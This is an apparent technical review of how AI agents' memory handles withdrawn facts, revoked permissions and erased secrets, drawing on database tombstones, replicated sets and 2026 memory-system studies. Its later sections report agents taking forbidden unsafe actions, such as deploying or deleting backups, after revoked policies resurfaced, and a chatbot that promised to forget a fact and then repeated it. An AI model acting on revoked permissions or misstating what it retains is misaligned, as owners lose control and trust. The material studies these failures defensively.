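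The first option soon becomes unworkable. If each turn has a 2 per cent chance of being withdrawn later, independently of the others, a note that depends on all forty turns remains valid with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. For a single line that depends on two turns, the probability is 0.98², or about 96 per cent. Repeated compaction makes this worse because each summary inherits everything the previous one depended on, so after a few rounds every line depends on the entire conversation.

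Giving each line its own sources solves the problem, but then a model usually has to decide which turns a line depends on. Another option is to keep the coarse link and use it only as a signal to rewrite the note from the remaining turns. Software build systems similarly rebuild whatever depends on a source file when that file changes. *MemShift* (2026) points out that they benefit because their rebuilding is deterministic. A summariser's rewriting is not deterministic, and given how often the summarisers in the experiments dropped rules, a rewrite that removes the load figure could also lose the Friday rule. It is safer to rewrite only the lines about capacity and copy the rest unchanged.

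### Whether models give up a conclusion with its evidence

A model might be able to work out what a retraction affects without explicit justifications. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. They asked each model a question, withdrew part of the evidence, and asked again with the whole conversation still in its context.

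In their simplest task, the model has to pick the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. Say B has priority and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. After the instruction "Withdraw 'B has priority'", B is still correct because it has the highest score. In other cases a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. The researchers also adapted three existing datasets, one about tracking changing situations (bAbI) and two about logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives average accuracy when the model answers without written reasoning and, in brackets, when it writes a short reason first.

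| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, answer should stand | After, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100% | 46.7% (74.5%) | 93.1% (91.8%) |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% (79.8%) | 56.4% (80.1%) |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% (53.5%) | 81.3% (80.9%) |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% (41.2%) | 42.3% (58.4%) |

On the selection task, the models nearly always gave up a conclusion when they should, but they also gave it up in more than half the cases where other evidence still supported it. On bAbI, the more common error was keeping an answer that should have changed. On ProofWriter, the models often made both errors, but they had answered only about half the questions correctly to begin with. The selection task is the clearest evidence because every model started from a correct answer.

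Some of the written reasons show that after one candidate's priority was withdrawn, a model would compare only the other two, as if losing priority had disqualified the first. This again confuses "withdrawn" with "false". An agent in the release example would make the same mistake if it heard about the load test and concluded that two servers can't be enough, although the hosting company's measurement shows that they are.

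Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence helped little. In a subset of five models, it raised accuracy on answers that should stand by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning on the same kind of task raised it by 32 to 53 points, depending on the dataset. Training on the selection task alone raised accuracy by only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so the models may have learned the task more than the principle. Model size did not reliably predict performance either. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B kept the correct candidate in 17 per cent of cases, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 91 per cent.

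Park and colleagues didn't test any of the large developers' flagship models, which may do much better. But the models they did test had all the evidence in context, along with exactly which statement had been withdrawn. After compaction, an agent's context may contain neither.

### Blocking first and repairing afterwards

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies recorded dependencies to an agent's long-term memory. Its system keeps a graph of items such as summaries, stored tool results and learned procedures, with an arrow from one item to another if the agent used the first to produce the second. Separate links between items on similar topics help the agent search its memory but are not used for repairs.

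When a user deletes or corrects an item, or a tool changes, MemoRepair follows the arrows to everything derived from it. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. It blocks all these items, so that the agent can't use them during the repair.
2. It works out how to replace each one. It can rerun a calculation, have a summary rewritten from the sources that remain valid, or retrain a skill. If none of these is possible, the item stays blocked.
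3. It chooses which repairs are worth making. If item i has value wᵢ and its repair costs cᵢ, the system picks the set with the largest total of wᵢ − λcᵢ, where λ sets how much cost matters. It may choose an item only if it also chooses every affected item that the repair needs. A standard graph algorithm, minimum cut, finds the best set exactly.
4. It carries out the repairs, tests the results and releases only those that pass and whose own sources are back in service.

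If the agent in the release example used this system, withdrawing the load test would block the plan even if the hosting company's measurement also supported it. The agent could use the plan again once the system had rebuilt it from that measurement. Doyle's system would have kept the plan in force throughout, but only if it had recorded both reasons.

The researchers tested MemoRepair on records of tool use (ToolBench) and of long tasks with memory (MemoryArena). Six existing memory systems, among them Mem0 and Zep, left 70 to 94 per cent of the affected items available, and over 92 per cent of the agents' subsequent actions relied on invalid information. With MemoRepair both figures were zero. This follows from the design, since the system blocks everything the graph reaches and the researchers gave it a complete graph. How much it could bring back is the more informative result:

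| What happened to the source | Restored, ToolBench | Restored, MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Tool changed | 36.5% | 17.0% |

The percentages exclude items that the system classified as irreparable from the start. An agent will probably lose more of its conclusions after a retraction than after a correction, because only a correction supplies new material to rebuild them from. On MemoryArena, most items derived from a deleted source couldn't be rebuilt without it.

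MemoRepair restored 91 to 94 per cent as many items as a policy of attempting every possible repair, at 57 to 76 per cent of that policy's repair cost. The repair cost doesn't include the work of recording the dependencies in the first place. Repairs took about half as long without blocking, but all the affected items remained available in the meantime.

Much of the benefit came from blocking alone. On a scale where 0 means that no task is affected, the score for deletions in ToolBench was 2.78 if the system did nothing, 1.96 if it only removed the affected items and 1.60 with MemoRepair. The score penalises missing and outdated items and doesn't measure the agents' success at their tasks, so it is a poor guide to how much users would notice. A developer who doesn't have the resources for the repair machinery could still start with blocking.

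Memory that has become part of a model's weights needs separate treatment. When the researchers tested a skill that the developers of ToolBench had trained into a model, blocking and repairing the stored items had almost no effect on the outdated training, and only a further round of training suppressed it.

### Incomplete dependency records

The zero in these results depends on a complete record of which items were derived from which. Zhao and colleagues deleted a small share of the arrows at random to see how quickly the guarantee fails. The last column shows the expected result if each item were connected to its source by a single chain of 19 arrows and losing any one of them hid the item. An item would then be hidden with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹, where p is the share of missing arrows.

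| Missing arrows | Affected items still available | Expected for a chain of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The real graphs are surely not simple chains, but the fit suggests that small gaps do so much damage because an arrow missing near the source hides everything further down.

Looking up dependencies takes little computation once they are recorded. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a program that had the correct dependencies found every affected item, including indirect ones, and a retraction query took less than a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns. Most of the work is in recording the dependencies, since a model has to state its reasons for every conclusion and each summary needs room for them.

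A model is also unlikely to record 99 per cent of dependencies correctly. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a system in which a model extracts justifications from dialogue, but the model sees only part of the memory and so can't link a new item to one outside that part. *PACMI* (2026), a truth maintenance system for agent memory, takes the dependencies from annotations and leaves extracting them from ordinary text to future work. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that a wrong judgement about a dependency can make the agent miss a necessary revision or carry out an unnecessary one.

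These are good reasons not to promise complete withdrawal, but weaker reasons to keep no records, because the harness can log coarse links automatically. When the model writes a new note, the harness can list the turns and notes it gave the model, along with the original sources of those notes. Each note then links directly to the turns behind it. With one direct link instead of a chain of 19, losing 1 per cent of the links would hide about 1 per cent of the affected items instead of 17 per cent.

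Such a log shows what the model read, not which parts it used. *MemShift* argues that handling revoked consent requires knowing what an item depends on, which a record of what the model read only approximates. If the agent writes a note at turn 180 with the whole conversation in its context, the log lists all 180 turns and doesn't help identify which ones the note depends on. Coarse links are most useful when the harness summarises short stretches separately or gives a sub-agent only a few documents.

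A model can then examine the notes the log picks out. *TRACE* (2026) divides the work similarly. A first pass proposes many pairs of statements where the later one might invalidate the earlier, and a second checks each pair against the original messages. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary. Both passes rely on a model's judgement, so the method can still miss a dependency that nobody stated.

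When the test team withdraws its result at turn 150, the harness could block every capacity estimate and plan whose logged sources include turn 30, and ask the model which of them still hold. The results of Park and colleagues suggest that the model may reject some it should keep. Wrongly rejecting the two-server plan would mean redoing one calculation. Wrongly rejecting a rule like the ban on Friday deployments could lead to a bad release, so the harness should let only the owner's own messages change the owner's rules. When the harness withdraws a conclusion, it should mark the record as withdrawn and keep it, since somebody may later ask why the agent ordered two servers. *PACMI* notes that a withdrawn record is still the right answer to a question about the past.

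## Why databases record deletions: tombstones and the return of old copies

Distributed databases keep records of deletions to stop old copies from restoring deleted items, which is more urgent than keeping them to answer questions about the past. These databases store each item on several machines, called replicas, so that the data survives if one fails. If a user deletes an item from one replica and the database keeps no record of the deletion, another replica that still has the item can restore it when the two next exchange data. The release agent has the same problem when it reopens the old load-test report at turn 230.

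### Death certificates

*Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989; first presented in 1987) gives an early and clear account of the problem. Xerox had several hundred servers that translated names into machine addresses, and many held copies of the same directory. To keep the copies alike, each server regularly picked another at random and compared contents with it. Where they differed, the entry with the later timestamp replaced the older one.

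This procedure can't pass on a deletion that simply removes an entry, because nothing is left to copy. Suppose server A deletes the entry for a printer and server B still has it. When they compare, B has an entry and A has nothing, just as if the printer were new and its entry hadn't reached A yet. So A copies the entry back from B, and the printer is "resurrected".

Demers and colleagues solve this by replacing the deleted entry with a death certificate, a timestamped record of the deletion. The stored value and timestamp change from (v, t) to (NIL, t′), where NIL means "no value" and t′ is later than t. The certificate spreads from server to server like any other entry and replaces old copies because its timestamp is later.

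Certificates took up space, so the servers had to discard them at some point. They could wait until every server had confirmed receipt, but in a network of that size some server was often down for hours or days. Or they could discard certificates after a fixed time, such as 30 days, and accept that an older copy might sometimes return.

Dormant death certificates reduce that risk. Most servers discard a certificate after a time τ₁, while r randomly chosen servers keep a dormant copy for a further time τ₂. If one of them meets an old copy of the deleted entry, it reactivates the certificate, which then spreads to every server again. With n servers and a steady rate of deletions, keeping every certificate everywhere for a time τ takes space proportional to nτ, while the dormant scheme takes nτ₁ + rτ₂. The two are equal when

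τ₂ = n(τ − τ₁)/r

For 300 servers, τ = 30 days, τ₁ = 15 days and r = 4, this gives 1,125 days, so the network can keep records of deletions for about three years in the space that 30 days of certificates would need. The scheme fails if all four chosen servers break down, which has a probability of 2⁻⁴, or about 6 per cent, by the time half of all servers have failed.

Reactivating a deletion can wrongly remove an item that somebody has since restored. Suppose the owner revokes the deployment permission at turn 140 and grants it again at turn 170. At turn 230 the agent finds a copy of the original grant from turn 12, so the harness reactivates the revocation. If the harness dates the revocation to turn 230, the revocation also cancels the new grant. Demers and colleagues avoid this by giving each certificate two timestamps. The original timestamp never changes and determines which entries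 the certificate cancels, while the activation timestamp is updated at each reactivation and determines how long the certificate circulates.

### Tombstones and the grace period

Cassandra, an open-source distributed database, uses the same method. According to Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones*, a deletion inserts a timestamped tombstone, and queries then ignore any earlier value of that item. Cassandra keeps the tombstone for a grace period, ten days (864,000 seconds) by default, so that a replica that was offline has time to reconnect and receive it.

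When the replica returns, the others send it notes of the writes it missed, but these notes may be incomplete. The dependable method is a repair, in which replicas compare their data and copy whatever differs. Cassandra doesn't start repairs by itself. Apache Cassandra's *Repair* advises operators to repair every machine at least once every seven days if the grace period is ten days.

The following timeline shows what can happen without a repair. Replicas A, B and C all hold the same record at the start.

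| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | C goes offline |
| 2 March | A user deletes the record, and A and B write tombstones |
| 12 March | The grace period ends |
| 13 March | A and B discard the record and its tombstone |
| 20 March | C comes back online, still holding the record |
| 21 March | A repair finds the record only on C and copies it to A and B |

If C had returned on 6 March and a repair had run by the 11th, the repair would have copied the tombstone to C instead.

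Even weekly repairs may not be enough, as Sun (2025) pointed out on a Cassandra mailing list, because a repair works through the data in order and can take days. In Sun's example, a five-day repair starts on day 0 and checks an item first. A user deletes the item on day 1, and with a ten-day grace period, its tombstone expires on day 11. The next repair starts on day 7 but doesn't reach the item until day 12. In general, if repairs start every P days and take D days, an item can go P + D days without a check. With this grace period, weekly repairs must therefore each take less than three days, and Sun has often seen full repairs take that long.

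ScyllaDB, a database compatible with Cassandra, can keep each tombstone until a repair has brought it to all replicas, instead of relying on a timer. ScyllaDB's *Preventing Data Resurrection with Repair Based Tombstone Garbage Collection* describes this option. If a repair is late, tombstones take up disk space for longer, but the deleted data doesn't come back.

### Old copies on the same machine

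Deleted data can also return without a second replica. Cassandra writes new values and tombstones to new files instead of editing existing ones, and it merges the files from time to time. Engineers call this design log-structured and the merging compaction. Unlike the compaction of an agent's memory, this merging follows fixed rules and doesn't use a model to write a summary.

Suppose a machine has three files. The oldest contains a customer's address, the second contains the tombstone for that address, and the third contains unrelated data. If the machine merges the second and third files and drops the tombstone, the address in the first file becomes valid again. Apache Cassandra therefore drops a tombstone during a merge only under these conditions:

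- The tombstone is older than the grace period.
- The merge includes every file with older data for the same partition, which is a group of rows that Cassandra stores together. Files whose data for that partition is all newer than the tombstone don't count.
- If the operator has turned on an additional safeguard, a repair has already covered the data.

An agent can make the same mistake if its harness summarises a conversation in blocks. Suppose it summarises turns 1 to 100 separately from turns 101 to 200, and at turn 140 the owner writes "you no longer have my general permission to deploy". The first summary contains the permission, which the owner gave at turn 12. The second block contains the revocation but not the grant, so the model may leave the revocation out of its summary as already settled. Under Cassandra's rule, a summariser may drop a revocation only if the same compaction also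 covers every block that could contain the grant.

### Deletion in replicated sets

Computer scientists have worked out more exact versions of these rules for conflict-free replicated data types. These are data structures that replicas can change independently and later merge, always with the same result. A set of permissions in force could be one.

The simplest design that allows deletion is the two-phase set. As *Abstract unordered and ordered trees CRDT* (2012) describes it, each replica keeps a set A of everything anyone has added and a set R of everything anyone has removed. Both sets only grow. Replicas merge by taking the union of their A sets and the union of their R sets, and the current contents are the items in A that are not in R. The entries in R are the tombstones. They are permanent, so nobody can add a removed item again, and an owner who had revoked the deployment permission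 could never grant it again.

The observed-remove set fixes this by giving every addition a unique tag. Bieniusa, Zawirski and colleagues (2012), in *An Optimized Conflict-free Replicated Set*, define it with a set E of tagged elements and a set T of tombstones. Removing an element moves all the tagged copies that the replica has seen from E to T. When a replica merges with another, whose sets are E′ and T′, it computes

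E ← (E \ T′) ∪ (E′ \ T) and T ← T ∪ T′

where \ means "without". If the turn numbers serve as tags, the release agent and a sub-agent that hasn't yet heard of the revocation would merge their permissions like this:

| | In force (E) | Tombstones (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent after turn 140 | none | (deploy, 12) |
| Sub-agent | (deploy, 12) | none |
| Both after merging | none | (deploy, 12) |
| Main agent after a new grant at turn 170 | (deploy, 170) | (deploy, 12) |

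Without the tombstone, the merge would have returned the old permission to the main agent. The new grant has a different tag, so the tombstone doesn't affect it.

If one replica adds an element while another removes it, and neither knows about the other's change, the addition wins in this design. That is a poor rule for permissions. If two people share authority over the service, and one revokes a permission in one session while the other grants it in another, the agent would go ahead. With a remove-wins set, the agent would ask first, though the question may prove unnecessary.

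Bieniusa and colleagues also show how to avoid tombstones. Each replica numbers its own additions and stores the highest number it has seen from every other replica. When a merge brings in an element that the replica doesn't have, it compares the element's number with the highest it has seen from the replica that added it. If the element's number is higher, the element is new. Otherwise, somebody has removed it. The record of deletions then shrinks to one counter per replica.

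A harness could do this with turn numbers by keeping a complete list of the grants in force and recording the last turn the list covers, say 200. If a sub-agent then passes on a grant from turn 12 that isn't on the list, someone must have withdrawn it. The list has to be complete, because a grant that the harness lost by accident would look withdrawn too. Losing a permission this way leads to an extra question, but if a prohibition is lost, the agent might do something forbidden.

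A design that keeps deletion markers needs a rule for when to discard them. Discarding a marker as soon as every replica has received the deletion can be too early. Suppose every agent has received a revocation, but a note that one sub-agent wrote earlier, which mentions the old permission, is still waiting in a queue. If the marker is gone when the note arrives, the note can bring the permission back. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) uses a stricter condition called causal stability. A message is causally stable at a replica once every message that can still arrive there was sent by a replica that had already received it. In a remove-wins set, a removal has to stay on record at least until then. If the network fails, no further messages become stable and the markers accumulate, but the replicas can keep working.

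### When a marker may go

These systems all approximate the same rule, that a marker may be purged only when no reachable store can still supply an older copy. Cassandra uses a grace period to estimate when that will be, ScyllaDB waits for a repair to confirm it, and systems that use causal stability determine it from the order of messages.

A store is reachable if the agent can read it, even if the harness can't change it. The release agent has several such stores.

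| Store | Old copy it could supply | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|
| Live context | The messages from turns 12 and 30 | When compaction removes them |
| Summary | A line based on either message | When the harness removes the line |
| Memory store | A saved note of the permission | When the harness deletes or corrects the note |
| Sub-agent | The permission it received with its task | When it has stopped and the main agent has read its last report |
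| Project folder | The load-test report, or a file that repeats the permission | When someone removes or corrects the file |
| Transcript on disk | Both original messages | Never, as long as the agent can search it |
| Backups | Any of the above | When the backups expire |

A ten-day timer works for Cassandra because an offline replica usually comes back within days, but it would be too short here because the agent may open a file in the project folder a year later. The transcript also contains the withdrawals, but a search for "requests per second" could find the original statement in turn 30 and miss its withdrawal in turn 150. The marker for the load test therefore has to last as long as the agent can read the report or the transcript, which probably means until the project ends.

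Markers kept that long take little space. Markers for 200 withdrawals, at 30 tokens each, would take 6,000 tokens, or 3 per cent of a 200,000-token window, and their size on disk is negligible. The harness can treat most of them like dormant death certificates and store them outside the context. When the agent opens the old report at turn 230, the harness finds the matching marker and adds a warning to the file's text before the model reads it.

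Restoring a backup needs care because it brings back many old copies at once. ScyllaDB has a setting that stops it from discarding tombstones while an operator loads data, since loading tools may write values with old dates. An agent's harness could likewise keep all its deletion markers and apply them to the restored notes before the agent reads them.

### When applying a withdrawal is enough

The purge rule also applies to an agent's harness. As long as an older copy of a withdrawn permission or fact could return, the harness must keep a marker recording the withdrawal. If no older copy can return, applying the withdrawal is enough.

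Some systems meet this condition. DataStax's *How is data deleted?*, a guide to Cassandra, allows a grace period of zero on a cluster with only one machine, because no other replica can bring the deleted data back. The equivalent for agents is an assistant with a single conversation and no files, sub-agents or long-term memory. If its harness rewrites the whole context at each compaction and keeps no searchable transcript, it can delete a permission without keeping a record of the deletion.

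Expiry dates also reduce the need for markers. DataStax notes that a table doesn't need regular repairs if every record gets an expiry date when it is created and nobody deletes records by hand. Each copy then expires on its own. Similarly, the permission "you may deploy without asking until Friday" needs no marker after Friday if every copy includes the date. Granting permissions for a week at a time therefore limits the harm from a lost revocation, as long as every summary keeps the date.

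Most agents that do long projects can read files and old notes, so they need markers. When a permission is revoked, the new rule can serve as the marker. If the context says "since turn 140, ask before every deployment" and a project file contains a grant from turn 12, the turn numbers show which one prevails. Retracting a fact adds no new rule, so nothing in the context would contradict the old report if the agent found it. The withdrawal of the load test therefore needs its own marker, even if the harness has removed the figure and the plan from every store it controls.

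### Where agents differ from databases

A tombstone works because every copy of a database record has the same key, but statements in ordinary language have no key. A colleague's email could repeat the load test's result as "each box copes with about four thousand hits a second", without containing the test's name or the digits 4,000.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that a fact can survive in other text after the message that stated it is gone. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later wants this removed. Even after the messages that name the city are deleted, a reader can still work it out from later replies. In another, the model receives only the last five messages, but the location survives because a reply repeated it before the original message dropped out. In one of the paper's examples from commercial products, Microsoft's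 Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and assured the user that it wouldn't retain it, then mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, give each claim in an agent's memory something like a key. Each claim has a unique identifier and a second handle, which a program derives from the claim's subject, property and standardized value. A retraction that names the identifier cancels one copy and misses the colleague's email, while one that names the handle cancels every claim with the same content, including copies that arrive later.

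The handle can also suppress valid claims. If a new, sound load test gives 4,000 requests a second, the old retraction would suppress its result, because the subject, property and value are the same as in the withdrawn claim. This would again treat a withdrawn claim as a false one. A developer could avoid this by including the specific test in the subject, but then the retraction would no longer match the email, which doesn't mention the test. A model would also have to turn the email into a structured claim correctly before a program could compare it with the retraction.

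Databases also depend on timestamps to tell which version is newer. Turn numbers give the order of events in a single conversation, but several agents or sessions may have no common order. According to *S-Bus* (2026), most multi-agent systems lack synchronised clocks. Timestamps written by the agents themselves would be unreliable, so in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) the software between the agents and the memory adds a time and an identifier to each note as it arrives.

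Going by when a note was saved can bring back a withdrawn fact, though. If the agent reads the old report at turn 230 and saves "one server handles 4,000 requests a second", the note is newer than the withdrawal at turn 150. A program that always keeps the latest entry would restore the figure. In the Xerox network, a copied entry kept its original timestamp. An agent's note similarly needs the date of its source as well as its own.

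If the order of two conflicting statements is unknown, the memory can keep both and let the agent check which one holds. Volkov and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where every method had the same opportunities to check. Agents that kept the conflicting statements in memory, and held off when the evidence was close, always succeeded after checking. Those that kept only one statement succeeded in 60 per cent of cases and acted on a wrong belief in the rest. But on 282 questions from an existing benchmark, both kinds of memory produced correct answers 97.5 per cent of the time, because the latest statement was usually right. Keeping both statements is mainly useful when the latest one may be wrong and the agent has a way to check.

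The last difference is that the model may read the marker itself. A database applies its tombstones before it returns results, so the user never sees them, but an agent's harness may put the marker into the prompt. A marker such as "The test team withdrew its figure of 4,000 requests a second" gives the model the figure as well as the fact that it was withdrawn. If a calculation requires a number and the model finds only this one, it may use it (the next section covers tests of such markers in memory products). A safer text for the prompt is "server capacity is unknown; don't use the load test reported at turn 30". The harness can keep the number outside the prompt and use it to recognise old copies.

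### Erasing content and keeping a record

A deletion marker that repeats the withdrawn statement is harmless if the statement is about a load test, but not if it is a secret. Suppose Alice tells an assistant her door code and later asks it to forget the code. If the memory then records "deleted: Alice's door code is 74200", it still contains the code. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, has this fault because its delete operation copies the text of the deleted memory into a history table. In a small trial, the researchers asked mem0 to delete its memories of three secrets. None of the remaining memories mentioned them, but all three were still in the files on disk.

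Summaries and notes can also leak deleted information. Ameur and colleagues inserted made-up secrets, such as door codes, into long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark and had two Qwen2.5 models summarize the conversations and extract facts from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and checked what an attacker with all the files and current encryption keys could recover.

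| How the system deleted the message | 1.5 billion parameters: secrets recovered out of 35 | 7 billion parameters: secrets recovered out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| Destroying the message's own encryption key | 22 | 67 |
| LinEra, the researchers' system | 0 | 0 |

The counts include cases where the attacker learned only what a secret was about. But in 60 of the 71 cases, the larger model had copied the exact secret into a summary or note, and destroying the original message's key did not affect those copies.

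LinEra encrypts every memory with a key that it computes from the keys of that memory's sources. When a user asks it to forget a message, it permanently removes its ability to compute that message's key, and therefore the keys of any summaries based on the message and any later notes based on those summaries. All of these become unreadable, even in old backups, and the system doesn't have to find them. MemoRepair also follows such dependencies, but it only stops the agent from using the affected items and doesn't protect their text from someone who steals the files.

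To give this guarantee, LinEra has to count everything the model saw while writing a memory as a source, so it also erases memories that had nothing to do with the secret. As with the note that covered forty turns, the loss grows with the number of turns each memory depends on. When the larger model summarised whole sessions, its summaries depended on 181.5 turns on average, partly because the model also read earlier summaries. Forgetting a random 1 per cent of the turns erased 73 per cent of its memories. When the same model wrote notes from four turns at a time, the loss fell to 3.8 per cent.

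With session summaries, these losses cut the score for how closely answers matched the correct ones from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages brought it back to 27.9. With four-turn notes, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. Short notes therefore seem better for agents that may have to erase things, at least with models of this size. Larger models may copy secrets more or less often, but LinEra's protection doesn't depend on that.

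An erased secret can come back. If Alice also wrote the code in an email, the agent can read it there and save it again. To prevent this, the harness needs a marker that identifies the secret without revealing it.

The simplest option is to store an identifier. In an example from Apache Cassandra, a stored tombstone contains only the record's key and the times of the deletion. An agent's marker could contain a random message number, the date and the reason. Such a marker reveals little, but it matches only copies that have the same number, so it wouldn't match the email.

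A program can find exact copies of a text anywhere by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from the text. This fails if a single character differs, and a hash can also reveal a short secret. A five-digit code has only 100,000 possible values, so anyone who can guess the wording of the sentence containing it can hash the sentence with each value and see which hash matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this until somebody steals the key, and the attacker in the LinEra tests has all the current keys.

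To recognise paraphrases, the harness could store an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. But as Ameur and colleagues note, much of the original text can be reconstructed from its embedding. Some leakage is hard to avoid, because anyone who can use a stored marker to check whether a new sentence repeats the secret can also use it to test guesses about the secret.

The harness therefore has to distinguish a request to withdraw something from a request to erase it. The test team wants the agent to stop relying on its figure but has no reason to hide it, so the marker can include the number, the source and the date. The same is true of most revoked permissions. When a user asks the agent to forget a door code, the harness should erase the text and everything derived from it, and keep at most an identifier. The agent might then learn the code again from another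 source, but a marker detailed enough to prevent that would keep part of what the user wanted erased. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have personal data erased "without undue delay", so erasure should usually take priority for such data. If the user says only "forget that", the agent should ask whether they want the information withdrawn or erased.

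## Marking a record as withdrawn and enforcing the mark

When a user wants a statement withdrawn but not erased, the memory store can overwrite the old record, delete it, add the new statement beside it, or mark the old record invalid and keep it. The table shows what each method does to the permission from turn 12 when the owner starts requiring approval in turn 140.

| Method | Store after turn 140 | Main risk |
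|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The approval rule, in place of the permission | If the store matches the wrong record, it destroys something unrelated |
| Delete | The approval rule only | An old copy can bring the permission back |
| Append | Both, with equal standing | The agent may follow either |
| Mark invalid and keep | Both, with the permission marked as ended | The search may ignore the mark |

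A record marked as withdrawn keeps its old text, so an auditor can later find out what the agent had permission to do. But the mark protects the agent only if the program that searches the memory enforces it.

### Two dates for each record

A store that keeps old records has to track two time periods for each one. Valid time is the period in which a statement is true. Recording time, which database engineers call transaction time, is the period in which the store lists the statement as current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) traces the distinction to a 1985 taxonomy by Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn. The SQL standard has covered both periods since 2011.

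Suppose the release agent's harness copies new messages into memory every 50 turns:

| Record | Valid time | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may deploy without asking | Turns 12 to 140 | Turns 50 to 150 |
| The agent must ask before every deployment | From turn 140 | From turn 150 |

If a sub-agent that relies on this memory deploys at turn 145, the valid times show that it had no permission, and the recording times show that its memory still listed one. An auditor needs both to tell whether the memory was updated late or the agent ignored the new rule.

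A retraction affects only the recording time. The servers did not change at turn 150, when the test team withdrew its load test. If the store ended the figure's valid time at turn 150, it would imply that a server handled 4,000 requests a second until then, and a query about capacity at turn 100 would return the withdrawn figure.

### Marks that the search ignores

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether revoked records still reach an agent and change what it does. They used five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which shares Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. Each store received a revoked policy and the policy that replaced it. The researchers then searched the store with an ordinary question and gave the results to an agent, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the revoked policy allows a deployment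 with a single reviewer, and the new policy forbids this. Nine models made each decision ten times. The models received only the text of the records, without dates or status, which the researchers describe as standard practice.

In the main experiment, the researchers wrote the records and any revocation mark into the stores themselves, except in Zep, which can't accept a fact that is already revoked. Langmem and cognee deleted the old policy. Mem0 hides expired records by default, so the researchers also ran it with that setting off. Mem0's search then ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario, as did Graphiti's in its default configuration. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2 per cent of trials with Graphiti and 42.1 per cent with mem0.

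The table combines the two configurations, with 1,620 trials for each defence.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Search filter that leaves out revoked records | 0% |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the prompt showed which policy had been superseded. The check on actions did better, but it compared them against the text of the revoked policies, which a real system would rarely have.

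Shen and colleagues state in their abstract that no system enforces revocation by default. This is too strong for mem0, which returned no revoked policy and caused no unsafe action in 810 trials with its default setting. The comparison between mem0's two settings is still the clearest evidence that the search causes the problem, because the stored data were identical. It is less certain that revoked policies would rank first in other data, because Shen and colleagues wrote the revoked policies themselves and think they ranked first because their wording was more absolute.

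The average also covers very different scenarios. Agents approved the deployment in 77.8 per cent of trials. In the five scenarios where the system prompt itself forbade the unsafe action, the rate was 12.9 per cent, and one scenario about deleting backups accounted for most of that. Those five differed from the others in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure how much a rule in the prompt helps. The rate by model ranged from 15 per cent for Grok-4-Fast to 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33 per cent. The larger models were not consistently safer.

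*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found the same fault in Graphiti using facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search did not use the marks and put the current fact first for only 34.7 per cent of questions. Ranking valid records first raised this to 83.3 per cent.

### Getting the revocation recorded

A filter can't exclude an old record that the store never marked. In ordinary use, the store has to infer from the text that a new statement replaces an old one. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving the systems plain text in which the new policy contradicted the old one. Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. Mem0, langmem and cognee recorded it in none and stored both policies.

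This is the most worrying result in the study for the release agent, because a developer could switch on every available filter and still leave most revocations without effect. Zep also doesn't return a record's status to the application, so the application can't filter out even the records that Zep did mark as revoked.

Missing marks didn't always lead to unsafe actions. With Graphiti, agents took the unsafe action in 10 per cent of trials after the plain-text input, compared with 44 per cent in the main experiment, perhaps because some of the wording about one policy replacing the other survived in the stored facts. With Zep, the rate was 45 per cent.

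Graphiti marked a much larger share of the outdated facts in StaleBench, about 88 per cent. Murshed generated the sentences stating these facts from templates in which only one value changes, so they are easier to match than policies written in prose. Murshed also found that version 0.1.118 of mem0 compares new statements with stored ones and decides whether to update the stored ones, but version 2.0.11 no longer does this when it takes in text.

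A harness can mark the old record as soon as the owner revokes a permission, rather than relying on extraction. To do this, it must identify which record to mark, and the store's interface must allow marking.

### A guard between the store and the agent

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that checks search results before the agent reads them. It first removes any record marked as revoked in the store. When two of the remaining records seem to contradict each other, it withholds the older one. The application receives the withheld records separately, with the reason, and the guard deletes nothing from the store.

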